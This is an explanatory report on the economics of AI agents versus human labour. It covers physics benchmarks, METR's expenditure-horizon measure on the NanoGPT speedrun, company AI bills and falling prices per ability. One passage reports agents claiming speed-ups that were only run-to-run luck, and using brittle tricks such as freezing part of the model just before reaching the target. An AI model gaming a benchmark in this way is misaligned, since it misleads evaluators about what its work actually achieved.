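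Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five AI agents that could use the web and run programs, with no limit on spending. The last column of the table below shows the average cost per problem if an expert did every problem the agent got wrong, spending eight hours on each at $100 an hour.

| Agent | Solved, out of 50 | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer | With an expert redoing failures |
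|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | $69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | $258 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | $369 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 | $470 |

If the expert's day is valued at $800, GPT-6 Astra's cost ratio is about 0.003, and its average bill equals less than a minute and a half of the expert's time. DeepSeek's model has the lowest cost per correct answer, but it leaves so many problems for the expert that using it costs about 20 times as much as using Astra once the expert's time is included. It used 27 times as many tokens as Astra, but its own bill was about a third of Astra's.

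The GLM figures use list prices, but Chandra and colleagues paid $180 through a subscription for work that would have cost $683 at those prices. They ran each agent on the full set only once, so another run might change the scores by a few problems.

Human experts also made mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but after the experts corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, those answers turned out to be right. A fair comparison would divide the human cost by the human success rate, just as cost-of-pass divides the AI's cost by its success rate. If experts got one calculation in ten wrong, a correct answer would cost about $889 instead of $800, not counting the time it takes to find the error.

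Physicists doing new research don't have an answer key. They could give the problem to two different agents and see whether they agree, which would cost about $7 with Astra and Opus. But two agents can make the same mistake. On the black hole problem, both Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. If a physicist had to spend two hours checking each of Astra's answers, the cost per problem would rise from about $2 to about $200, a quarter of the cost of doing the calculation by hand.

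The comparison with a world expert may also understate the cost of human work, because few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Supervisors often give calculations like these to graduate students, who might take two weeks. At $25 an hour, that work would cost $2,000, more than twice the cost of the expert's day. But the student would also learn how to do research, which the cost ratio leaves out. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should now assign such problems only to train students.

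These are "turn-the-crank" problems, in which someone has already chosen the question and known techniques can answer it. Chandra and colleagues say that a large part of research is finding a good question and changing it when it proves too hard, and that current agents are poor at this. They also had to rewrite many of the questions so that the answers would be numbers. If a person would otherwise have done the whole project alone, the AI's cost should include the time a physicist spends choosing and stating the problem.

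Longer physics projects cost more to run, though still little compared with paying a person. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting cost an average of $26.91 a run, more than 11 times its cost per problem in *TheoPhysEval*. It worked for about an hour and three quarters per run. Half of the runs cost less than $15.24, but one in 20 cost more than $90. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, averaged $5.33 a run.

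Even a $90 run costs less than an hour of a physicist's time at $100 an hour. The cost of checking the result is harder to estimate. If the physicist needs a day to work out whether it is correct and worth publishing, that costs $800, about 30 times as much as an average run.

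## Does the answer change as more work is bought?

Each of the physics calculations had one correct answer, so an agent was finished once it found that answer. Much other work has no natural end. For example, a company can always pay for another week of work on making a program faster. An AI may be cheaper than people for the first small improvements but more expensive after that.

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to measure this. An analyst takes a problem with a numerical score, plots the score that people reach against the money spent on them, and plots the same curve for an AI agent. The agent's curve tends to rise fast and then flatten, whereas the human curve starts lower and keeps climbing. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cross:

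X = sup{ x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach with x dollars, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest such x. The agent makes more progress than the person for the same money below X, and less above it. The agent's budget must cover both its tokens and the computing power for its experiments.

### What a 1% speed-up costs a person

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants always use eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, but they can change almost anything about the training program. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records, and the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two.

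To draw the human curve, METR needed to know what that progress had cost, so it interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records. They estimated that six of these, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time had gone on ideas that failed. METR also asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, however, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, and correcting for that gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, equivalent to a $300,000 salary, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

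That figure probably leaves out a lot of human effort. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours per record counted in the interviews. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these were small. Each of the two had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, or roughly $300 a record, compared with about $3,600 for labour.

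METR (2026) had already studied the history of the records. The early ones mostly borrowed known techniques, and each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour. Later ideas were more often original, and the price rose to around $2,500. It then stayed there while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, so the human curve is close to a straight line over that range. METR had expected progress to get harder as people used up the good ideas, and doubts that the price would hold over a wider range.

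### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR gave six AI models the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and had each try to beat it alone. A run lasted up to five days, with 32 chips and a budget of up to $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress but scored zero. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were only lucky. When METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, these two models' gains vanished. Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's price, a person would have needed $3,750 to match Opus 4.8. If both models used the full $10,000, the cost ratio for the whole run was about 2.7 for Opus 4.8 and about 4 for GPT-5.5.

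In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments. The agents had all 32 chips available continuously and probably used them wastefully. METR expects a better set-up to cut the cost without changing the horizons dramatically, because an agent whose curve flattens sooner still crosses the human line at nearly the same point. An agent that never gets past 1.5% crosses that line at $3,750 whether it spent $3,000 or $300 finding its improvements.

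The contest's maintainer reviewed the ideas of the two best agents and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
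|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Multiplying the human cost by ten multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120. Some hours went uncounted, so the true cost is probably above $2,500, which would make the real horizons longer than METR's main estimates. Counting only the changes that the maintainer would accept shortens the horizons. Even $14,400 is less than 6% of the $250,000 of labour that METR thinks people have put into the contest.

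### Why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain

If an agent beats a person with $1,000, running it ten times won't necessarily produce ten times the progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, where the possible improvements to a program are apples on a tree. The agent is a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach every branch.

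Suppose there are 100 apples, 20 of them low. For each $1,000, the robot picks 80% of the remaining low apples, and the person picks 10% of all the remaining apples.

| Money spent | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 19.2 | 19 |
| $3,000 | 19.8 | 27.1 |

The robot's second $1,000 buys only 3.2 apples because its first run took most of those within reach. A second identical robot would do no better. The expenditure horizon here is just over $2,000. The general formula is

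share of apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share of apples that the robot can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and r_H and r_A are their picking rates. Money spent on the robot appears only in the first term, so no amount of it brings down the high apples.

The best plan is to start with the robot and switch to the person when the next dollar would buy the same number of apples from either. In this example that happens after about $790, long before the horizon. By then the robot has picked as many apples as the person would for about $1,475, a saving of roughly $685. METR suggests this saving as an alternative measure and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, though it is harder to estimate.

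The speedrun results fit the fruit-picking model fairly well. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different values for a few settings. Human contestants invented Muon, a new method of adjusting an AI model during training, which cut the time by 21% and which several developers of much larger AI models now use. Under the fruit-picking model, earlier agents' work also shortens a later agent's horizon, and the March record already contained some improvements made by AI. Each more capable agent should find improvements that earlier agents could not, producing a new burst of progress. The fruit-picking model may understate what agents can do, because it ignores the possibility that a person's discovery lets agents find further improvements.

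### The same crossing in 2024 and 2025

METR found the same pattern, before it had a name for it, in RE-Bench, its 2024 test of AI research engineering. RE-Bench compared agents with 61 human experts on seven tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with more time they scored twice as high as the agents. The curves for agents and people also crossed in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. The models in both tests were far weaker than today's, so the results are out of date as a guide to what agents can do. The RE-Bench cost curves also left out the computing power used for experiments, which was the largest expense in the speedrun runs.

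### Cheaper for how much work?

On open-ended work, the cost ratio between an agent and a person depends on how much progress the buyer wants. Suppose a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500, and an agent also reaches 1% at $2,500, but the agent's speed-up grows only with the square root of what it spends.

| Speed-up wanted | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
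| 0.1% | $25 | $250 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | $625 | $1,250 | 0.5 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,500 | 1 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $5,000 | 2 |
| 4% | $40,000 | $10,000 | 4 |

One forecaster could conclude from the second row that AI now optimises programs more cheaply than people, while another could conclude the opposite from the last row. A cost-parity clause has to state an amount of work to settle the question.

Google DeepMind's critical level for automated research sets the amount of work indirectly, because it covers all the work of a research team. If the team costs $10 million a year, its budget is about 3,000 times Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300, so an agent that is cheaper than people only up to that horizon is far below the level. The Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost leaves the amount open. The agent in the table would stay within that limit for speed-ups of up to 5%,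 where it costs $62,500 and a person costs $12,500.

The difficulty with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is deciding what counts as a task. If making a program 1% faster and making it 20% faster are separate tasks, "every task" includes both. Machines would then have to be cheaper for every amount of progress people can achieve, so the two curves could never cross.

### If the curves never cross

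An agent that does at least as well as people at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon. METR writes that if this were true across all of frontier AI research, it would count as "automated AI R&D" under many definitions. It adds that comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score would still be useful then. An agent's price could also be given in dollars per 1%, as for the human contestants.

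Lower prices alone wouldn't make an agent better than people at every budget. If Opus 4.8 were free but never got past 1.5%, a person with more than $3,750 would beat it. In the apple-picking model, the robot has to reach the top of the tree. It would also be hard to show that the curves never cross, since an agent that leads throughout a $10,000 test might fall behind at $1 million.

The curves can also fail to cross because the agent is behind from the start, as GPT-5 was. This seems to happen with some kinds of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

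### Newer models, and people working with agents

METR's six runs are already out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that they did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had added no newer expenditure horizon to its research notes by mid-November 2026.

The closest later evidence is Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest about the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the model. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. The published scores imply that Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in its first 24 hours and took another week or more to close the next 41%. Its progress seems to have slowed, but at a much higher level than that of older models. Prime Intellect measured progress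 against days, so we can't work out from these figures how much money could be spent on Fable 5 before a person became better value.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

METR lists several other limits. The method works badly when progress comes in rare breakthroughs, because neither curve is smooth enough to estimate. Developers may have trained their models on the speedrun, which could distort the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they did. Models may also remember later records. When METR started some runs from a 2024 record, it found signs of this and left those runs out of its estimates.

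The most important limit is that the horizon measures agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script with a randomly assigned AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6. At $150 an hour, the better model saved about $540 of human time, before counting the difference in token costs. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show where a person with an agent overtakes a person alone.

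METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. A company's progress can speed up even if each agent alone soon runs out of ideas, as in the apple-picking account, because the company keeps replacing its agents with better ones and has people working alongside them. Outsiders can't easily check how much the better agents and the people each contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

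## What do companies' AI bills show?

Tests like METR's measure AI's cost per task, while a company sees its total spending. In 2026 some companies and engineers reported AI bills larger than the pay of the people using the tools, and several news outlets took this as evidence that AI was still more expensive than human workers. In the best-known remark, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios in April that his team's spending on computing was "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Fortune, 2026).

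### Nvidia, Uber and "tokenmaxxing"

Catanzaro runs a research team, and AI research takes a great deal of computing power even if nobody uses an agent. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), published that same month, described a shortage of AI chips inside the company. If a team of 20 researchers costs $500,000 each, its payroll is $10 million a year. If the team also keeps 1,000 chips running all year at $3 an hour each, the chips cost about $26 million, or 2.6 times the payroll, even if no agent does any of the researchers' work. Catanzaro's remark doesn't separate computing for experiments from computing for agents, so nobody can use it to calculate how the cost of agents compares with the cost of people.

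Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber had used up its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, so it was spending about three times as fast as planned. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already", according to Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026). Exceeding this budget doesn't mean that Uber spent more on AI than on staff.

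Orosa reports in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* that about 5,000 engineers had access to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and that heavy users cost up to $2,000 a month each. Even if all 5,000 had cost that much, the bill would have been $120 million a year, about 3.5% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025.

Some workers' tokens do seem to cost more than their pay. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, who told The New York Times, "I probably spend more than my salary on Claude". A few heavy users have run up bills of more than $150,000 a month, a rate of more than $1.8 million a year. Engineers call competing to use the most tokens "tokenmaxxing".

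AI spending can also replace wages in a company's budget without AI doing the work. Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, partly to "offset the other investments we're making", according to its memo. If those investments are mostly data centres, Meta is paying for AI with money it used to spend on staff. That doesn't show whether AI could do those people's jobs, or at what price.

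### $2,400 a day at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, and they show very fast growth. Its median researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median was more than $600 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. The October median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the top researchers' bills at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's dollar figures all value tokens at the prices outside customers pay.

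Some researchers cost less than $2,400 a day and others cost more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that pay in the field ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a few "superstars". *The OpenAI Pay Ratchet Effect* (JL, 2026) reposts a press story that gives a median of $538,860 and links it to OpenAI. The table divides each salary by 250 working days.

| Researcher | Pay per year | Pay per working day | $2,400 as a multiple of daily pay |
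|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | $50,000 | $200 | 12 |
| METR's rate for the NanoGPT speedrun | $300,000 | $1,200 | 2 |
| Median linked to OpenAI | $538,860 | $2,155 | 1.1 |
| "Superstar" | $30 million | $120,000 | 0.02 |

At list prices, a typical OpenAI researcher's agents probably cost about as much as employing the researcher. The two costs would be equal if benefits and overhead came to 12% of pay, and the true share is likely to be higher. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, though, and Mink notes that the August figures don't include what the company spends to run the agents. If OpenAI's cost were 30% of the list price, as SemiAnalysis estimated for one Anthropic model, the median researcher's agents would cost about $720 a day, a third of the researcher's pay.

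The comparison may also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that researchers' use had recently been doubling at about that rate. A bill that doubled every month would overtake an ordinary salary within a year, even if each task were cheap.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team. If a team of ten, each paid $538,860 a year, lost four members for three months, it would save about $8,600 a day in pay. The remaining six would use $14,400 of AI a day at list prices, so on these figures the median respondent valued the agents at less than their list price. At 30% of list price, the agents would cost $4,300 a day, half of what the team saved. This is weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents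 pay for neither their colleagues nor the AI, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the price used.

### Cheap tasks and large bills

A company can have a large AI bill even if each task costs little, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose an engineer costs $1,000 a day and completes four small jobs, at $250 each. The engineer then starts using agents that complete 50 such jobs a day at $30 each. The AI bill is $1,500 a day, one and a half times the engineer's pay, but the cost ratio for each job is 0.12. Without agents, 50 jobs a day would take 12 or 13 engineers.

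OpenAI says its customers' spending rises because better models make more work worth doing. It sells the models, so it has an interest in that explanation, and the extra work isn't always worth buying. A company can lose money on AI even if the AI is cheaper than a person on every job. If the 50th job is worth only $10 to the company, paying $30 for an AI to do it loses $20, even though a person would have charged $250.

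OpenAI's agents also increasingly give technical help and monitor training runs, including some work that no researcher would have spent the day on. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This saves the support staff time, which is left out when a researcher's AI bill is compared only with that researcher's pay.

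Success rates also differ by task. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but about 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. If each attempt costs $10, a successful check costs about $13 and a successful piece of serving code costs $40, but a company's total bill combines the two.

Some of the spending is waste. Uber ranked its teams on a leaderboard by how much AI they used, which rewards engineers for starting agents whether or not the results are useful. Meta bases performance reviews partly on AI use, according to Landymore. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of any company's bill is waste. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Uber had since reduced its cost per token, which would lower the bill for both useful and useless work.

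Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said that the company might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to connect its increased use of AI with, say, 25% more useful features for customers. His remark is a reason to doubt that the spending was worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that people would have done the same work for less.

To find out whether AI does its work more cheaply than people, a company would have to price the same work both ways. It could randomly assign 400 similar software jobs, half to engineers using AI agents and half to engineers working without AI. It would then count everything spent to get each result accepted by a reviewer, including failed attempts and supervision, plus any repairs over the following months. If the agent half used $8,000 in tokens and 500 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour, it would cost $58,000. If the other half took 1,200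 hours, it would cost $120,000, making the cost ratio 0.48. Such comparisons are rare even in research. METR notes that most tests of AI on AI research report no human baseline at all, or only the score that people reach after eight or 40 hours.

OpenAI's figures allow a rougher calculation. A researcher who costs $2,155 a day costs about $270 an hour, so a daily AI bill of $2,400 breaks even if the agents finish nine hours of work that OpenAI would otherwise have paid a researcher to do. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so a three-hour task yields about 1.4 hours of finished work on average. A researcher would have to give the agents six or seven such tasks a day to break even, or about eight if each took 15 minutes to check.

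That seems achievable, since agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But the 46% applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI reports that a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the delegated tasks a person would otherwise have done.

### What would the rewrite have cost by hand?

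A few companies have estimated what people would have cost. In 2026 the software-hosting company GitHub used its coding assistant, Copilot, to rewrite the program that runs the Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the engineer who led most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

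Suppose the team had five engineers who cost $300,000 a year each. By hand, the rewrite would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million, so the $120,000 spent on tokens gives an AI-to-human cost ratio between 0.04 and 0.08. One engineer's time over the roughly 14.5 weeks of the project adds $84,000 at the same rate, which raises the ratio to between 0.07 and 0.14.

Review could cost more than either. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) contrasts the project with headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work went through 128 bundles of changes, with automated tests and human review. The bundles averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Reading every line at 400 lines an hour would have taken reviewers 2,000 hours and cost another $300,000, bringing the total to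 about $504,000 and the ratio to between 0.17 and 0.34. GitHub's reviewers may have read much less and relied on the tests, in which case the review was cheaper but people checked less of the code.

The human cost is the less reliable figure in the ratio. It is one engineer's estimate, the engineer's employer sells the product that did the work, and nobody is going to redo the job by hand to check. Paying people to do the rewrite may not even have been a real alternative. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), GitHub's own account, describes the project as one that "wasn't affordable before agents". If so, GitHub would otherwise have kept the old program and spent nothing. The rewrite then saved no wages, and GitHub spent an extra $120,000 on AI in exchange for better software.

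The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how rough such estimates can be. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used Claude to move about 500,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, and quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to do it by hand, with other development frozen. YouTube Summaries, a site that condenses videos, puts the team at three engineers and the average Bun engineer's salary at about $160,000. It also lists two large rewrites done by hand, both of which took far longer.

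| Basis for the human cost | Engineer-years | Cost at $160,000 a year | Ratio with a $165,000 AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner's estimate for Bun | 3 | $480,000 | 0.34 |
| Moving TypeScript's code to the language Go | 10 to 16 | $1.6 million to $2.6 million | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Dropbox's new file-syncing program | 24 | $3.8 million | 0.04 |

The Dropbox project is a poor match for Bun because it was a complete redesign and the programs differ in size. Still, the choice of comparison changes the ratio by a factor of eight.

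The AI bill is uncertain too. Willison (2026) reports that the work used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion tokens reread from the cache and 690 million output tokens before the new code went in. The same tokens would cost about $89,000 at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, a later model. Sumner didn't pay either amount, because Anthropic's staff use its models for free.

Rewrites also suit AI especially well. The old program defines what the new one has to do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked whatever language Bun was written in. The tests automated most of the review, which is a large expense in office work, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost in a rewrite is probably lower than in ordinary software projects.

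### The MIT study of computer vision

Several articles about Catanzaro's remark cited an MIT study in support. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees* (2026) described it as finding that automation made economic sense in about 23% of jobs, with people cheaper in the other 77%. But the study, *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, covered only computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. It examined which visual tasks in the American economy would be worth automating, and the 23% is a share of the wages employers pay for those tasks, not of jobs.

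Their method had three steps:

1. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to do it.
2. They estimated what it would cost to build and run a vision system with that accuracy.
3. They compared that cost with the wages a firm would save, given how many of its workers did the task and how much of their time it took.

One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking whether ingredients have gone off takes about 6% of a baker's time, so automating it would save at most

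5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400 a year

A camera system that recognised spoiled food would cost far more than that. It might pay for itself in a chain with hundreds of bakeries, because it would cost about the same to develop. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected automation to spread faster if suppliers sold vision systems to many firms, or if the systems became much cheaper.

The study compares AI costs with wages better than a company's total bill does, because it prices the same task both ways and estimates which a particular firm would choose. But the 23% figure is out of date and doesn't apply to language models. In the bakery example, most of the cost comes before the system starts checking eggs. A company that uses a general model such as Claude pays mainly for use, and the developer has already spread the cost of training over millions of customers, much like the outside suppliers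 that Svanberg and colleagues had in mind.

The GDPval study by Patwardhan and colleagues makes part of the same comparison for language models, but it leaves out the cost of fitting the AI into a particular company and how often that company needs the task done. With GPT-5, one attempt followed by a review saved about $55 on the average $361 task. If connecting the model to a firm's files and training the staff cost $20,000, the firm would need to do about 360 such tasks to recover that money. At two tasks a week, that would take about three and a half years.

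## How fast does the price of a given ability fall?

A cost ratio holds only for the date it was measured. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents an attempt on GDPval's office tasks, but a newer model may do the same work for a few cents. Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed ability falls range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers measured. For abilities that were recently at the frontier, the better estimates are mostly between 5-fold and 13-fold a year.

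### Building a price series

To measure the fall, researchers hold the ability fixed and let the model change. They choose a test and a score, find the models that reach at least that score, and record the cheapest one on sale at each date. In symbols, the fixed-capability price is

P(s, t) = min { p(m, t) : score(m) ≥ s }

where s is the chosen score, t is the date and p(m, t) is the price of model m on that date.

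Epoch AI used this method in March 2025. One of its series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which random guessing scores 25%. Six models in turn set a new low price for that score:

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
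| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI gives 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line to all six prices, and that line starts above the first price, at $53, and ends below the last, at $0.08. The actual decline was uneven. The price dropped from $6.00 to $0.50 in one week, when Anthropic released a small model, and then hardly moved in the last seven months.

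The measured rate also depends on the test. By the same method, the price of matching GPT-4 fell about 16-fold a year on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and nearly 80-fold a year on a ranking based on people's votes between chatbots. "GPT-4-level ability" therefore doesn't have a single price.

### Why the estimates differ

Across six tests, Epoch AI found that the price of a given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The top figure is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and is based on only four models. Their trend line falls 53-fold in seven months, which comes to nearly 900-fold only if the same pace continues for a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

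These are prices per token, which can fall while the cost of an answer rises. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it generated 20 times as many per answer, each answer would cost twice as much.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing a whole run of a test. They took the tokens each model had used, multiplied them by the lowest price on archived web pages, and fitted

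log(price of a run) = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · t

where β₂ shows how fast the price changes over time for a given score. (They convert the score to a scale on which moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%.) They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

On GPQA Diamond, the price of a run fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. It fell 11.7-fold a year on a practice version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 4.7-fold on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The software estimate comes from 13 data points, and its confidence interval includes no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the three estimates as roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They say their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start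 in April 2024 and so miss the market's first years, and they have almost ten times as many models per test.

Their results also depend heavily on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Someone who wants an AI to do work that was at the frontier last year can expect a much bigger price drop than someone whose work an old, cheap model already does well.

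The newest large estimate shows a similar pattern over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold) and more slowly for games (7-fold to 10-fold). When a model first reached a score, the cost of that score was falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it was falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up.

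The main example comes from the fast early period. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 1/725 of the price. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

Other estimates fall on both sides of these. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025, which is a fall of roughly 60-fold a year. The estimated halving time ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 months, depending on how the line is fitted. Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol and colleagues, who introduced cost-of-pass, found falls of 24.5-fold a year on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on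 the harder examination. If those figures include the human expert who takes over when every model fails, as Erol and colleagues' other averages do, that would explain some of the difference between the two rates. An expert's fee doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper, and experts would handle more of the harder problems.

| Estimate | What the price buys | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A million tokens | 9-fold to 900-fold |
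| WeirdML | One coding task | About 60-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer in mathematics | 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | One test question | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One run of a whole test | 5-fold to 10-fold |

The per-task estimates are the ones to compare with the cost of human workers, but none includes the time a person spends checking the result, which falls much more slowly, if at all.

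### What makes the price fall

A model's running cost depends mainly on how many of its parameters it uses for each token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and a model with fewer of them needs fewer calculations to write a word.

Distillation is one way to get the same ability from fewer parameters. A developer has a large, expensive model solve many problems and write out its reasoning, then trains a much smaller model to imitate those answers. The small model doesn't have to discover the methods itself. Distillation also helps explain why the price of a new ability falls so soon after the ability first appears, because once the expensive model exists, developers can train a cheap one on its output.

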